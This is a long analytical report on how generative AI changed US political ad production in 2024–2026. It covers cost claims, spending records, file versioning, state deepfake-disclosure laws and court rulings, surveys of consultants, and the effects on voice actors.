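Almost everyone who reported a saving had something to sell or a choice to defend. Vangelakos was launching a product, and Naffis's column argued for the kind of service that Adwave sells. The senatorial committee had just faced questions about its use of AI, and its spokesperson presented the savings as good stewardship of donors' money. In 2025 Wisecup was showing clients what FP1 could do with new tools. In 2026 he argued that a good AI-assisted ad needs an experienced creative director, which favored FP1 over competitors offering ads for a few hundred dollars. He also wrote that anyone who copied his process would fail to get his results.

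Wisecup's claim that the ads got better is no easier to check than the claims about speed. A script may get an A from Gemini mainly because it resembles 125 earlier prize-winning ads. Wisecup did not report testing the new scripts against his old five-minute ones on real voters, or checking whether his simulated voters reacted like real ones.

The savings also depend on what the ad maker would have done without AI. "Name That Nancy" was very cheap compared with a filmed game show, but a super PAC would probably never have built a game show set for a 30-second online spot. It might instead have bought an ad made from news clips and a voiceover, which would have made the saving much smaller. In the 2024 cycle, McCabe similarly said that computer-generated imagery would have made the Dixon video significantly more expensive and slower to produce. In both cases, AI let the ad maker produce something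 more elaborate than the budget would otherwise have bought, but that doesn't necessarily lower the client's bill.

Still, the basic claim about footage is credible. Wisecup named a specific ad and explained which costs FP1 avoided, and a generated studio doesn't have to be built. People with different interests, including an academic who was not selling ads, also agree on the direction of the change. The evidence for the size of the saving is weaker, because none of these ad makers has published the cost and working hours of a conventional spot alongside those of a comparable AI-made one.

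### What spending records could show

Federal spending records offer a way to test the claims without relying on the sellers. Outside groups must report each payment they make to support or oppose federal candidates, including the recipient, date, amount and purpose. Many groups list production separately from airtime. ProPublica's *Win Senate Independent Expenditures* (2024) shows the records of WinSenate, a Democratic group that spent $311 million in the 2024 cycle, before AI-made footage was common.

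WinSenate reported 41 payments for "Media Production Costs" from October 18 to November 2, 2024, not counting separate entries for digital ads. The median was about $12,200, the largest was just under $30,000, and only six were above $20,000. So the traditional price Vangelakos gave, $20,000 to $30,000, was near the top of what this large buyer was paying. The comparison is imperfect because late attack ads often reuse old clips and a single payment may not cover a whole spot. One payment was for $250, which may have paid for a small change to an existing ad.

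Production is a small expense for a buyer of this size. Over the same period, WinSenate reported spending about $123,000 on media production for its campaign against Dave McCormick in Pennsylvania and about $9 million on the matching media buys. If AI had made production free, the savings would have bought only about 1.4 percent more airtime.

A researcher could compare what the same group paid the same firm in 2024 and 2026 for ads of similar length in similar races. The Wesleyan list, though incomplete, would help separate the AI-made ads from the conventional ones. To measure speed, the researcher could count the days between an opponent's remark and the first airing of an ad that uses it. Nobody appears to have published either analysis for 2026.

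The payments would be an incomplete measure of production costs. Some entries combine production with airtime, including one of $795,000 for digital ads supporting Colin Allred in Texas. If a committee's own employees make an ad, the cost is part of their salaries and no separate production payment appears. The records also list what the client paid, which may differ from what the work cost the firm. If a firm spent a day on an ad instead of a week but charged its usual fee, the firm would keep the savings and the payment would not change.

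Federal records also leave out races for state office. "Name That Nancy" was an ad in a primary for governor, and the new clients Vangelakos described were running for offices such as state house seats. Anyone checking those two claims would need state filings, and the rules for those vary by state.

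## More versions for more screens, and the rules each must meet

Cheaper spots save a campaign more when it makes many of them. In October 2026 Divya Sridhar of BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation programs for businesses, wrote that campaigns were producing "more versions, for more screens, at unprecedented speed." The growth of CTV supports her point about screens, and ad makers' accounts of one-day productions support her point about speed. The number of versions is harder to check. More versions also mean more legal work, because a campaign has to get the required notices right in every file it releases.

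### How one spot becomes 72 files

Suppose a campaign has approved a 30-second widescreen spot in English and now wants versions with four different messages, such as taxes for small-business owners and health care for retirees. A language model can rewrite the script for each message, and an editor can swap in filmed or generated shots to match. Each version is also needed in Spanish, so software translates the script, a synthetic voice reads it, and the editor redoes the on-screen text.

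Four messages in two languages make eight ads. The campaign cuts each one to 30, 15 and 6 seconds, because online platforms sell shorter slots than television usually does. It then exports every cut in three shapes: wide for televisions, square for social media feeds and vertical for phones. That makes 72 files (4 messages × 2 languages × 3 lengths × 3 shapes). Adding a version of each with a second narrator would double the total to 144. If the campaign uses one narrator but runs the ads in three states that need different labels, the total is 216.

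Generative AI helps least with shortening an ad, since editors were already trimming 30-second spots to 15 seconds before it existed. It helps most with adding a new message or language, which used to cost much more because it could mean hiring another narrator or filming new scenes. Changing the shape falls in between. Cropping a wide picture to a vertical one of the same height removes more than two-thirds of it, which may include the opponent's face or the text at the side. AI image software can instead invent scenery above and below the original shot. An ad with no AI material in its television version would then have some in its phone version, and might need a label there.

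Seventy-two is a maximum, since a campaign would skip any combination it had nowhere to run. But someone has to watch every file it releases, looking for a mistranslated line, a missing payer notice or a visual error such as an extra finger. At five minutes a file, checking 72 files takes six hours and checking 216 takes 18, however quickly the software makes them.

The increase to 216 files mainly affects national party committees and outside groups that run the same attack ad in several states. A Senate candidate usually needs only one state's label. A national group could stay at 72 files by putting the strictest label on every version, provided no state requires wording that another would reject.

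### Who says they work this way

In Campaigns & Elections, Naffis of Adwave wrote that a campaign that used to build two or three main spots per cycle could now generate dozens of variations. It could run an economic message for small-business owners and a health care message for seniors at the same time, instead of relying on one. It also no longer had to finish the English ad before finding money for the Spanish one. Naffis wrote that most campaigns were "just arriving at this capability."

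*AI and the Future of American Politics*, an October 2025 essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, reports that the Republican firm Push Digital was using AI to create hundreds of ad variants for its clients automatically. That is the largest number given for a named firm. Push Digital's managing partner gave no such number when he announced the firm's AI services to Campaigns & Elections that year. He said its software could already build landing pages, the web pages people reach by clicking an ad, and would eventually launch these pages with new versions of the ads almost instantly.

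Those details suggest online advertising, where one version may differ from the next only in a headline or a picture. Hundreds of such variants are much easier to make than hundreds of finished videos. Schneier also mentions two progressive-aligned startups, Chorus AI and BattlegroundAI, whose tools generate ads for social media and other digital platforms. Sridhar's figure of "hundreds" describes what campaigns can do with the software, and none of these accounts names a campaign that ran hundreds of versions of a spot.

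### Why nobody can say how many there are

A direct test of Sridhar's claim would compare the number of distinct political ads in 2026 with the numbers in 2022 and 2024. Nobody appears to have published that comparison, either from AdImpact's data or from Meta's and Google's public archives of political ads.

The available figures don't show how many distinct ads campaigns made. Broadcast stations aired 567,000 political ads in August 2026, 16 percent more than in August 2022, according to The Desk's *AdImpact* (2026). That total counts every airing, so a single spot shown a thousand times adds a thousand. Campaigns could have reached it with fewer distinct ads than in 2022, or with many more.

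AdImpact also reports that its whole catalog held more than 1.8 million "unique creatives," or distinct ads, in June 2026, up from the 1.2 million it reported the year before in *Political Projections*. This 50 percent growth doesn't confirm the surge Sridhar describes. The catalog covers advertisers of every kind and accumulates over time, so it would have grown even if campaigns had made no extra versions.

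Bloomberg Government's *Here’s What I Learned Watching 1,309 Midterm Election TV Ads* provides a usable baseline for 2022. Its reporter used AdImpact's service to watch the House and Senate ads that had aired since Labor Day. Someone with the same access could repeat the exercise for the same weeks of 2026, but would miss ads that ran only online, where making another version is cheapest.

Anyone counting ads must first decide what makes two ads different. The files in the worked example contain four ads if only the message matters, eight if translations count separately, 24 if shorter cuts do too, and 72 if every shape does as well. Online archives complicate the count further because a campaign can enter the same video several times to reach different audiences. The Wesleyan Media Project's list of AI-made ads doesn't resolve this, because *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, the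 project's May release, counts "unique advertisements" and gives no figure for how many versions each one had.

It is plausible that campaigns made more versions of their ads, because AI tools make versions cheap to produce and the growth of connected TV (CTV) gives campaigns more reason to want them. The size of the increase is unknown.

### Whether more versions help

Naffis's warning about muddled messages draws on commercial advertising. Naffis wrote that companies advertising on CTV have found that a version's strength depends mainly on how clear its message is. The ads that do well are simple and direct, and run repeatedly in the same households. Splitting a small budget among many versions reduces that repetition.

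Supporters of high volume can reply that a campaign doesn't need to know in advance which message is best, because it can run several, measure the results and drop the weak ones, as consumer brands do. That works only if the results arrive in time and are reliable enough to show which ads are weak. CTV provides more data than broadcast television, such as whether a household later visited the advertiser's website, but Naffis warns that the feedback is slower and noisier than on social media.

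Random noise makes it hard to compare versions without a large audience. Suppose 1 percent of households visit a campaign's website after seeing one version and 1.5 percent after seeing another, which would be a very large difference between two ads. The campaign would have to show each version to about 7,700 households to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Testing all eight combinations of message and language would take about 62,000 households. A county candidate who buys ads for 5,000 households can't reliably compare even two versions. A Senate campaign can reach enough people, but late in the race it may have to choose before the data come in. Website visits are also a poor stand-in for votes, since committed supporters are probably the most likely to visit.

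Aaru's simulated voters could provide an answer sooner. Republicans who had used the service told Axios that it was good at reproducing the electorate of a particular area, but they offered no comparison of its predictions for a set of ads with real voters' responses. Without that comparison, a campaign could generate 72 files and use the simulation to pick one, but it wouldn't know whether the choice was better than a guess.

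Some extra versions of an ad are worth making without testing which performs best. A Spanish-speaking household needs the ad in Spanish, and a vertical video fills a phone screen. The case for making many versions is weakest when they carry different messages, which is also where generative AI has cut costs the most.

### What federal rules require

No federal rule requires a political ad to disclose its use of AI, as the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) notes. Dale Leal reported that this was still the case ten days before the vote.

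The Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign finance law, declined to write such a rule in 2024. According to Sridhar, it instead confirmed that its existing rules on fraudulent misrepresentation apply whatever technology a campaign uses. Those rules mainly concern people who pose as another candidate or party, or who raise money under false pretenses, and they don't require a label. The FEC does require a notice on online ads identifying who paid for them, but the notice doesn't have to mention AI.

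A producer's federal obligations are therefore much the same as before generative AI. Every version needs a payer notice that remains legible after the editor changes the ad's length and shape, but the new work comes from state rules.

### About 30 state laws

Published counts of states that regulate AI in election material range from 20 to 33, mostly because legislatures kept passing laws. The R Street Institute, a think tank, counted 20 states soon after a court first blocked one of California's laws in October 2024, and 18 of those required disclosure. Kuckuk (2025), of the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported 23 in April 2025. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019–Present* reported 28 on January 9, 2026.

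Five more states enacted laws between March and June 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*: Maine, Tennessee, Vermont, Maryland and Louisiana. That brings the total to 33, matching the number of states with at least one bill marked as enacted in the tracker. But a court struck down Hawaii's law, and Massachusetts's expired in February 2025, leaving 31.

MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also gives 31, as of July 2026, but it includes laws that courts have blocked, so its list probably differs from the tracker's by a state or two. *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, 2026), a public radio report from the same month, gives 30. The evidence doesn't support a more precise figure than "about 30" for the general election.

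The laws' requirements differ considerably. Texas and Minnesota ban certain deepfakes before an election, even if they are labeled. Minnesota's ban covers unauthorized deepfakes of a candidate circulated to injure the candidate or influence the election, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Maryland's ban applies all year. Oregon appears to require disclosure instead, so MultiState's inclusion of it in this group looks like a mistake. A 2024 Wyoming Legislature survey of state laws describes Oregon's law as a disclosure requirement, and Public Citizen's tracker shows no later enactment there. Sridhar's figures are also consistent with this, since 28 states with disclosure rules plus the bans in Minnesota, Texas and Maryland make 31.

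Some states dictate the wording of the disclosure. California's AB 2355, for example, requires political committees to include the sentence "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." Other states set a font size, and some let the advertiser choose the wording.

Colorado also requires the ad's metadata, the descriptive information stored inside the file, to contain the disclosure, the name of the tool that made the deepfake, and the date and time of its creation. A campaign that makes its 72 files with several tools over several days therefore can't copy one record into all of them. Utah also requires AI disclosures in the metadata of online ads. Sridhar warns that sponsor and disclosure data may be lost as an ad passes between campaigns, agencies, platforms and publishers.

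Time limits on the rules create more work for campaigns. Most states that have them apply their rules for the 90 days before an election. Montana uses 60 days for certain elections, and Texas uses 30. For the vote on November 3, those periods began on August 5, September 4 and October 4. An unlabeled ad that was legal in a 90-day state on August 4 could break the law the next day. The campaign could replace the ad on every station and platform running it, or label it from the start.

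Texas has had a deepfake ban since 2019, but it covers only the last 30 days before an election. A bill to require AI disclosures in political ads passed the Texas House in 2025 but stalled in the state Senate, and The Texas Tribune (2026) called AI in the state's political advertising "a free-for-all." In mid-January 2026, Ken Paxton posted a partly AI-generated video of Senator John Cornyn, his rival in the Republican primary, dancing with the Democratic representative Jasmine Crockett. The video ended with a disclaimer. A week later, Cornyn posted an AI-generated video of another rival, Representative Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog," with no disclaimer. Both videos came out before the 30-day window for the March 3 primary opened.

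Crockett released an ad on February 8, inside the window. It closes with an image of her in a huge crowd of supporters, which Google's chatbot Gemini identified as made with Google's AI. Her campaign did not say whether it had used AI. A ban on false footage of real people would probably not cover an invented crowd, but a general disclosure law might.

Many state laws also exempt satire or apply only to material realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. A producer therefore has to judge how believable each version of an ad looks, because a law may cover one version of a joke but not another.

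Enforcement seems to be rare, at least in Michigan. The state's law generally requires disclaimers on AI-generated political content, and Jackson reported in July that it had led to only one case, a suit by a state Senate candidate over a false portrayal. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican legislator who co-sponsored the law, credits it with keeping the state's AI videos to obvious satire. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, doubts that AI-specific laws make much difference. He would regulate deception by any method, including Photoshop or an actor. One lawsuit in one state is too little evidence to tell which of them is right. Under Brennen's approach, a producer wouldn't have to label a harmless AI-generated sunrise, but the rules would cover an ad that used a lookalike actor to deceive viewers.

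### Fitting the label into six seconds

A label that works in a television spot may fail when an editor shortens or reshapes the ad. Sridhar names six-second videos, audio ads and small mobile placements as the difficult cases.

The sentence California requires has eight words, which take a narrator a little over three seconds to read at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute. That is about a tenth of a 30-second ad but more than half of a six-second one, and the ad must also identify who paid for it. Putting the sentence on screen saves narration time, but the viewer then has six seconds to read it along with the payer notice and the campaign's own message.

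An audio ad has no screen, so the label has to be read aloud, which takes up speaking time. Text that is easy to read on a television shrinks to a fraction of its size on a phone. If the editor crops a wide picture to a vertical one, a line of text across the bottom loses both ends.

The label's position also matters, because a label that appears late can be cut or missed. In Paxton's autumn ad about James Talarico and the Book of Genesis, the notice appears 20 seconds in, so a version cut to the first 15 seconds would lose it. Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House, ended an attack ad against her opponent with a narrator saying, "This ad is a parody using AI video tools." Anyone who scrolled past before the end saw synthetic versions of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping but no notice.

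Platforms sometimes add their own labels. YouTube put the notice "Altered or synthetic content" on another video Crockett posted, which shows her and President Trump as babies. A campaign can't rely on these labels because they may lack the wording, duration or metadata that state law requires.

The safest method is to plan the label before making any versions. The designer can reserve space for it in each of the three shapes, and the writer can leave time for it in each of the three lengths. If the label won't fit in the six-second version, the campaign can make that version without AI material or drop it, which would reduce the 72 files to 48.

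### The ruling against California

California had several laws on AI in elections, and courts have treated them differently. AB 2839, passed in 2024, prohibited deceptive synthetic material about candidates in the 120 days before an election if it was likely to harm their reputation or chances of winning. Anyone who received such material could sue for damages. Candidates could publish deepfakes of themselves, and satirists could publish parodies, as long as they labeled them.

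Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law together with the satirical site The Babylon Bee and others. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Mendez accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but he considered the law viewpoint discrimination because it punished false depictions that hurt a candidate and not flattering ones. He also found that the law was too vague and that California had resorted to censorship without exploring milder remedies.

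Part of the decision concerns screen space, which is also a problem for producers. Under the law's size rules, the label would often have filled the entire screen, making some videos impossible to publish. Mendez cited an earlier case in which judges rejected a warning that would have covered 20 percent of an advertisement. He also wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke" in satire.

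Mendez also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates. He relied on federal rules for online platforms and gave no opinion on the free-speech arguments, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides filed briefs in January and March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls.

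Neither decision removed the eight-word label that political committees must use. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) noted after the first injunction that this separate requirement remained law. Campaigns advertising in California in 2026 still had to comply with it. AB 2355, which requires the label, could also be challenged, though. Mendez wrote that even laws meant only to provide transparency must pass the strictest constitutional test if they force people to say something, and a challenger could quote that passage.

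### An industry standard

Sridhar proposes that campaigns and advertising companies adopt a common baseline in addition to the state laws, based on the Political Advertising Principles of the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body. Sridhar describes the principles' common core as the sponsor's identity, notice that people can easily find, disclosure of important facts, a record of where the material came from, lasting records, and accountability. A purple "Political Ad" icon can link viewers to verified information about the sponsor and the campaign.

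Sridhar's employer, BBB National Programs, has a stake in wider use of the principles, which the column recommends. The organization runs the Digital Advertising Accountability Program, which monitors compliance with the principles, enforces them and can refer cases to government agencies.

The icon would still solve a problem in small ads, because it takes up very little of the screen and can link to a full explanation. But information about a sponsor doesn't tell viewers that the opponent's voice is synthetic, and most people watching a television spot have nothing to click. Sridhar presents the principles as a complement to the law, so a six-second ad in California would need both the icon and the eight words. The standard could, however, reduce record-keeping. A firm that stored the sponsor, the tools used and the date for each file in one format could use the same list to produce Colorado's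 metadata and the records other states require.

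## What surveys of political consultants found

Surveys cover many more consultants than the few ad makers who have given interviews, and the respondents are not named. AAPC, the consultants' trade association, surveyed its members in spring 2025 and again in March 2026. In less than a year, the share of members who used AI for work at least weekly rose from 59 to 83 percent, and the share who used it daily from 34 to 57 percent. Most members valued AI for office work, while far fewer counted pictures, voices or video among its most valuable uses.

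### Who answered

The polling firms 3D Strategic Research and Normington Petts collected 200 responses online between April 22 and May 4 for AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2025) and interviewed 15 members over Zoom. Microsoft, which sells AI software, sponsored the study, according to the AAPC Foundation's *AAPC Member Views on Artificial Intelligence in 2024*. The follow-up, AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), reports 213 responses from March 7 to 15, with a margin of error of 6.7 points.

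AAPC sent invitations by email and text message, and recipients chose whether to respond. The margin of error accounts for chance variation in a random sample, but not for the possibility that consultants who like AI were more likely to respond. The 2026 respondents were also mostly senior, with 57 percent owners or partners and only 2 percent in entry-level jobs. The survey did not include consultants outside the association.

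The growth could be exaggerated because the samples differed. The 2025 sample included 61 people whose membership had lapsed, and they may have been slower to adopt new tools than current members. But this can't explain much of the rise. If the 131 current members in that sample had already been using AI weekly at the 2026 rate of 83 percent, only about 9 of the other 69 respondents could have been weekly users.

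Consultants also seem to be well ahead of most American workers in using AI. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), which used a large, randomly recruited Gallup panel, found that 27.8 percent of Democrats and 22.5 percent of Republicans in the workforce used AI in their jobs at least a few times a week in the last quarter of 2025. Many workers' jobs involve little writing or research, so a high figure for consultants is not surprising.

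### Office work and finished ads

In both surveys AAPC asked members for the most valuable ways AI had helped their work. They could give more than one answer.

| Most valuable help from AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting proposals, presentations or internal client material | 32% | 38% |
| Summarizing or analyzing research, news or transcripts | 24% | 37% |
| Brainstorming for message or strategy | 27% | 34% |
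| Automating routine internal tasks | 23% | 28% |
| Writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals | 26% | 20% |
| Writing or refining ad scripts, talking points or speeches | 22% | 19% |
| Generating creative content, such as videos, graphics or ad copy | 12% | 16% |
| Coding or building campaign tools | 15% | 13% |

The clearest growth was in summarizing, which rose 13 points, more than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. The rise in creative content, from 12 to 16 percent, could easily be due to chance, as could the declines in fundraising copy and ad scripts.

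The 16 percent is a poor estimate of the share of consultants who made AI footage. It may be too high, because the category also includes ad copy and graphics, or too low, because AAPC asked what was most valuable rather than what members had done. A consultant who generates images every week but gets more out of research summaries might not have chosen it.

In May 2026, four political newsletter writers, including Katie Harbath of Anchor Change and the Republican strategist Eric Wilson, surveyed campaign professionals online and received 68 responses. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, 53 percent used AI to generate ad creative, 59 percent used it to draft copy, and about two-thirds used it for research and news monitoring. "Ad creative" can mean a headline as well as a video. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign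 AI use* reports that only 26 percent used image generators such as Midjourney and about 11 percent used AI video tools.

Both results could be true if many people in campaigns had tried AI on some part of an ad but few consultants considered ad-making its main benefit. Harbath told Campaigns & Elections that respondents were "mainly using it for behind the scenes stuff," despite all the talk of deepfakes.

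AAPC's members also do many different jobs, and only 26 percent of those who answered in 2026 worked in media consulting. The rest included pollsters, fundraisers and direct mail designers, many of whom don't make ads. AAPC did not break down the uses by line of work, so the figure for ad makers alone could be far above 16 percent. The AAPC Foundation wrote after the first study that creative professionals were leading adoption and were using AI for visuals and voiceovers. But only 9 percent of respondents in that study said they or their firm used OpenAI's video generator Sora, and only 6 percent said the same of the voice generator ElevenLabs.

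The daily-use figures, which get most of the headlines, don't distinguish between these kinds of work. AAPC asked members how often they personally used AI tools, so someone who polishes an email counts the same as someone who finishes an ad. "I use ChatGPT for little things all the time," one member told the AAPC interviewers in 2025. The question can also miss production work, since an owner who never uses a video generator may employ an editor who uses one all day.

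In 2026, AAPC also asked members how they currently used AI, and the answers are a better guide to the depth of use. Three-quarters used it for standalone tasks, such as asking a chatbot a question or generating a single piece of content. About 43 percent had made it part of their daily workflow across several tasks, and 31 percent used custom tools or automated workflows. Only 11 percent called it a core component of the services their firm delivered to clients. That figure is far below 83 percent, and it comes closest to measuring AI as something campaigns pay consultants for.

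These findings describe the spring, and both 2026 surveys probably came before most of the AI-made ads, since the Wesleyan Media Project added most of those on its list after May. In March, 53 percent of AAPC's members expected to use AI significantly more than in the 2024 cycle, and another 32 percent somewhat more. Production may have taken up a larger share of the work by autumn.

### Jobs, fees and the profession

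In 2026, 15 percent of AAPC members surveyed ranked job losses or a reduced need for skilled consultants among their top three concerns about AI in campaigns, compared with 16 percent the year before. Far more chose misleading deepfakes (63 percent) and misinformation (61 percent).

The question probably made the fear of job losses look smaller than it was. AAPC asked about the use of AI in campaigns, which invites people to think about voters, and each person had only three choices. The sample matters even more, because hardly any junior staff answered, and owners may see doing the same work with fewer employees as a saving rather than a threat. According to the AAPC Foundation, the 15 members interviewed in 2025 did not fear mass job losses either, and expected AI to free their staff for more valuable tasks.

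A Democratic consultant quoted in Campaigns & Elections' *Political Pros Weigh the Pros and Cons of AI* said the "boring stuff" that firms are under pressure to hand to AI is the work through which junior people used to learn the trade. Handing it over could hurt the profession even without layoffs, if firms hired fewer beginners. The consultant also acknowledged that politics might just need different skills, as it did when campaigns moved online.

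Neither AAPC report includes a question about fees or commissions, so the surveys don't show whether clients got any of the savings. The closest evidence is from 2025, when 9 percent of members named lower production costs, such as avoiding a video shoot, among the most valuable things AI had done for them, and 19 percent named them among the greatest opportunities ahead. The 2026 results include no comparable figure.

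Many consultants had clients who asked about AI, but few said most of those clients actively wanted it. In 2026, 56 percent of AAPC members surveyed said clients or prospective clients had asked about their use of AI in the past year. When AAPC asked about those clients' attitudes, 23 percent of members said most were open to AI but had questions or concerns, 13 percent said most cared about results and not methods, 10 percent said most were skeptical or resistant, and 8 percent said most actively wanted it. These four figures are probably shares of the whole sample, because they add up to 54 percent, close to the 56 percent whose clients had asked. That would mean about one in seven of the consultants whose clients had asked said most of those clients actively wanted AI. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Use Among Political Consultants is Booming. Here's How* (2026) instead treats the 8 percent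 as a share of the consultants whose clients had asked.

AAPC members were divided about how much the profession would change. In 2025, 41 percent expected AI to fundamentally transform campaigns and consulting, while 54 percent expected it to be a useful tool that would not transform them. By 2026, the share who thought its future impact would be positive had grown from 33 to 43 percent. AAPC presents this as growing optimism, which is fair on balance, but the share expecting a negative impact also grew, from 28 to 32 percent, and the group in the middle shrank.

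Large firms were adopting AI faster. In companies with more than 25 employees, 61 percent of respondents said their firm paid for enterprise or custom AI tools, compared with 14 percent in companies with five or fewer. About half of respondents at the larger firms had at least tried AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, as had a third at the smallest. Nearly everyone can afford a chatbot subscription, and 76 percent of respondents at the smallest firms had an individual one. If the main advantage comes from custom systems, AI could strengthen the large firms' position even though the basic tools are cheap.

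### The gap between the parties

In March 2026, 64 percent of Republican consultants used AI daily, compared with 49 percent of Democrats. Each figure comes from only about 96 people, so even if the sample had been random, the true gap could have been anywhere from about 1 to 29 points. But the gap is probably real, because AAPC found almost the same one in 2025, when the figures were 44 and 28 percent. Daily use rose by about 20 points in both parties over the year, which put Democrats above where Republicans had been the spring before.

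The survey of 68 people suggests that the parties differ most in using AI to make content. Anchor Change reports that 61 percent of Republicans used AI to generate images, video or audio, compared with 25 percent of Democrats. For ad creative, the figures were 68 and 39 percent. For research, 68 percent of Democrats used AI, compared with 58 percent of Republicans. Among Democrats, 32 percent had a formal AI policy and 21 percent had none, compared with 10 and 52 percent of Republicans.

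These percentages fit a sample of 31 Republicans, 28 Democrats and nine others. That would mean 19 Republicans and seven Democrats generated images, video or audio, a difference large enough to take seriously despite the small sample. The difference in formal policies is much less certain because it rests on nine Democrats and three Republicans. The respondents were also volunteers, many of them probably readers of the newsletters.

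The two 2026 surveys found very different rates of ChatGPT use among Democrats. In March, 77 percent of Democrats in the AAPC survey used ChatGPT. In May, 43 percent of Democrats in the smaller survey used it and 82 percent used Anthropic's Claude, according to Anchor Change. The surveys probably reached different kinds of Democrats or asked the question differently. Some Democrats may have switched tools, but a change that large in two months seems unlikely.

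Across both parties, 74 percent of the 68 respondents said AI would be essential to staying competitive within one or two election cycles. Sixty-three percent used AI daily, and another 24 percent used it several times a week. The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step* incorrectly gives the combined 87 percent as the figure for daily use. A third of respondents (33 percent) had no AI policy at all. This did not surprise Harbath, because campaigns come together quickly, shut down even faster and often lack written rules about other things too.

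Democrats were cautious even though 86 percent of them called AI essential in the same survey, compared with 65 percent of Republicans. Anchor Change argues that Democrats were more worried about how voters would react, since 61 percent were at least somewhat concerned about a backlash, compared with 52 percent of Republicans. Those percentages represent 17 Democrats and 16 Republicans, too small a difference to explain the Democrats' caution by itself.

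Reporters have heard stronger versions of the same explanation. Axios reported that many Democratic operatives were wary of privacy risks and worried about what AI could mean for their jobs. The Democratic strategist Larry Huynh told the outlet that plenty of Democrats used AI but that he did not see "the same level of skepticism on the Republican side." According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times report, progressive groups received angry emails about their use of AI and unionized staff feared for their jobs, while Republican strategists met less resistance inside their organizations. By contrast, few consultants in AAPC's survey ranked the worry about jobs highly, though most respondents run firms and are in a very different position from a campaign's unionized staff.

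Across the whole workforce, Democrats used AI at work more than Republicans did, but Bloom and Makridis found that the difference disappeared once they accounted for education, industry and occupation. The Republican lead among consultants may be specific to politics. A survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the research firm Penta Group found that 69 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats used AI daily, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). AAPC's figures don't adjust for firm size or type of work, so differences in these could explain part of the gap among consultants.

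Professional ethics explain only part of the gap in content. The AAPC asked members about a realistic AI-generated recording of a candidate reading a quotation that had appeared only in print, which is close to what the National Republican Senatorial Committee did with James Talarico's old posts. If the ad disclosed the use of AI, 48 percent of Republicans and 45 percent of Democrats considered it ethical. Without disclosure, 81 percent of Democrats and a smaller majority of Republicans, 68 percent, called it unethical.

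Some Democratic organizations had firmer rules. The National Democratic Training Committee rejected AI-generated videos of opponents, even if the words were real. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. A committee official told Axios that Gemini worked well with the committee's existing tools and that staff had used AI more in 2026 under the policy. The rule applied only to the committee's own employees, not to the outside firms that make most Democratic ads.

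## Consulting firms and voice actors

Most of the consultants who answered AAPC's surveys own or run firms, and few ranked job losses among their main worries about AI. The voice actors those firms hire had more reason to worry, since by the summer of 2025 some actors and agents were reporting less work, mainly on drafts of ads that voters never see. There is much less evidence about the effects on firms. Several consultants have predicted large effects on income and staffing, but hardly any have described one that has already happened.

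### Voice actors lost the drafts first

An ad often needs a narrator twice, first for the rough cut or demo shown to a client or focus group, and again for the finished version. In mid-2025 Campaigns & Elections' *AI Stokes Concerns Among Political Voiceover Talent* reported that political ad makers were using AI voices mostly for rough cuts and demos. Rebecca Pearcey, a partner at the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, said at a conference that June that she had begun using them for early drafts. She was wary of going further because she did not want to put voice artists or her own production staff out of work.

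Scott Lindman, an agent who has long represented political voice talent, said business had been slower than usual and suspected AI. Consultants he had worked with for 20 years told him it just wasn't busy. He was speaking in an off-year, with few elections, and expected work to pick up before the midterms, but he thought demos and focus groups should still have kept his actors busier. The article gives no figure for lost bookings, so the size of the decline is unknown.

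Ian Fishman, a voice artist in Minneapolis, wasn't worried about his own job. He said that AI had hurt less experienced artists who narrate rough cuts, while "the jobs that actually need actors" were fine. He thought that a synthetic voice couldn't tell a joke or a story, and that a campaign that used one disrespected voters. Fishman has an obvious interest in that view, but he and Lindman agreed about which work was disappearing.

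An actor who loses a demo job can lose more than the session fee, because ad makers sometimes hire the demo actor to voice the final ad. An ad maker who uses a synthetic voice for the demo may still pay a human for the final ad, but is more likely to call an actor the firm already knows. The number of final recordings could stay the same while newcomers lose their main way of getting that work. This is an inference from how ad makers hire, and no one has published figures on who got the work.

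State disclosure laws may have protected some of voice actors' work on final recordings. Campaigns & Elections found that ad makers were reluctant to rely on AI on the air because the rules vary by state. A producer who hires a human narrator doesn't have to find out whether a synthetic voice requires a label. Some AI voices aired anyway. In the 2025 Republican primary for governor of New Jersey, Bill Spadea's campaign ran an ad in which an AI imitation of Jack Ciattarelli's voice read statements about Donald Trump that Ciattarelli had made in print. An ad maker without voice-imitation software would probably have paid a narrator to read them.

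### The closure of Impressive Talent

Lisa Ristau, who founded the agency Impressive Talent in 2017, was the most worried of the people interviewed in 2025. She said AI was "definitely" affecting her business and wondered whether anyone would need the agency in a few years. She had become uneasy about posting her actors' voice samples on its website, because software can clone a voice from only a few seconds of audio.

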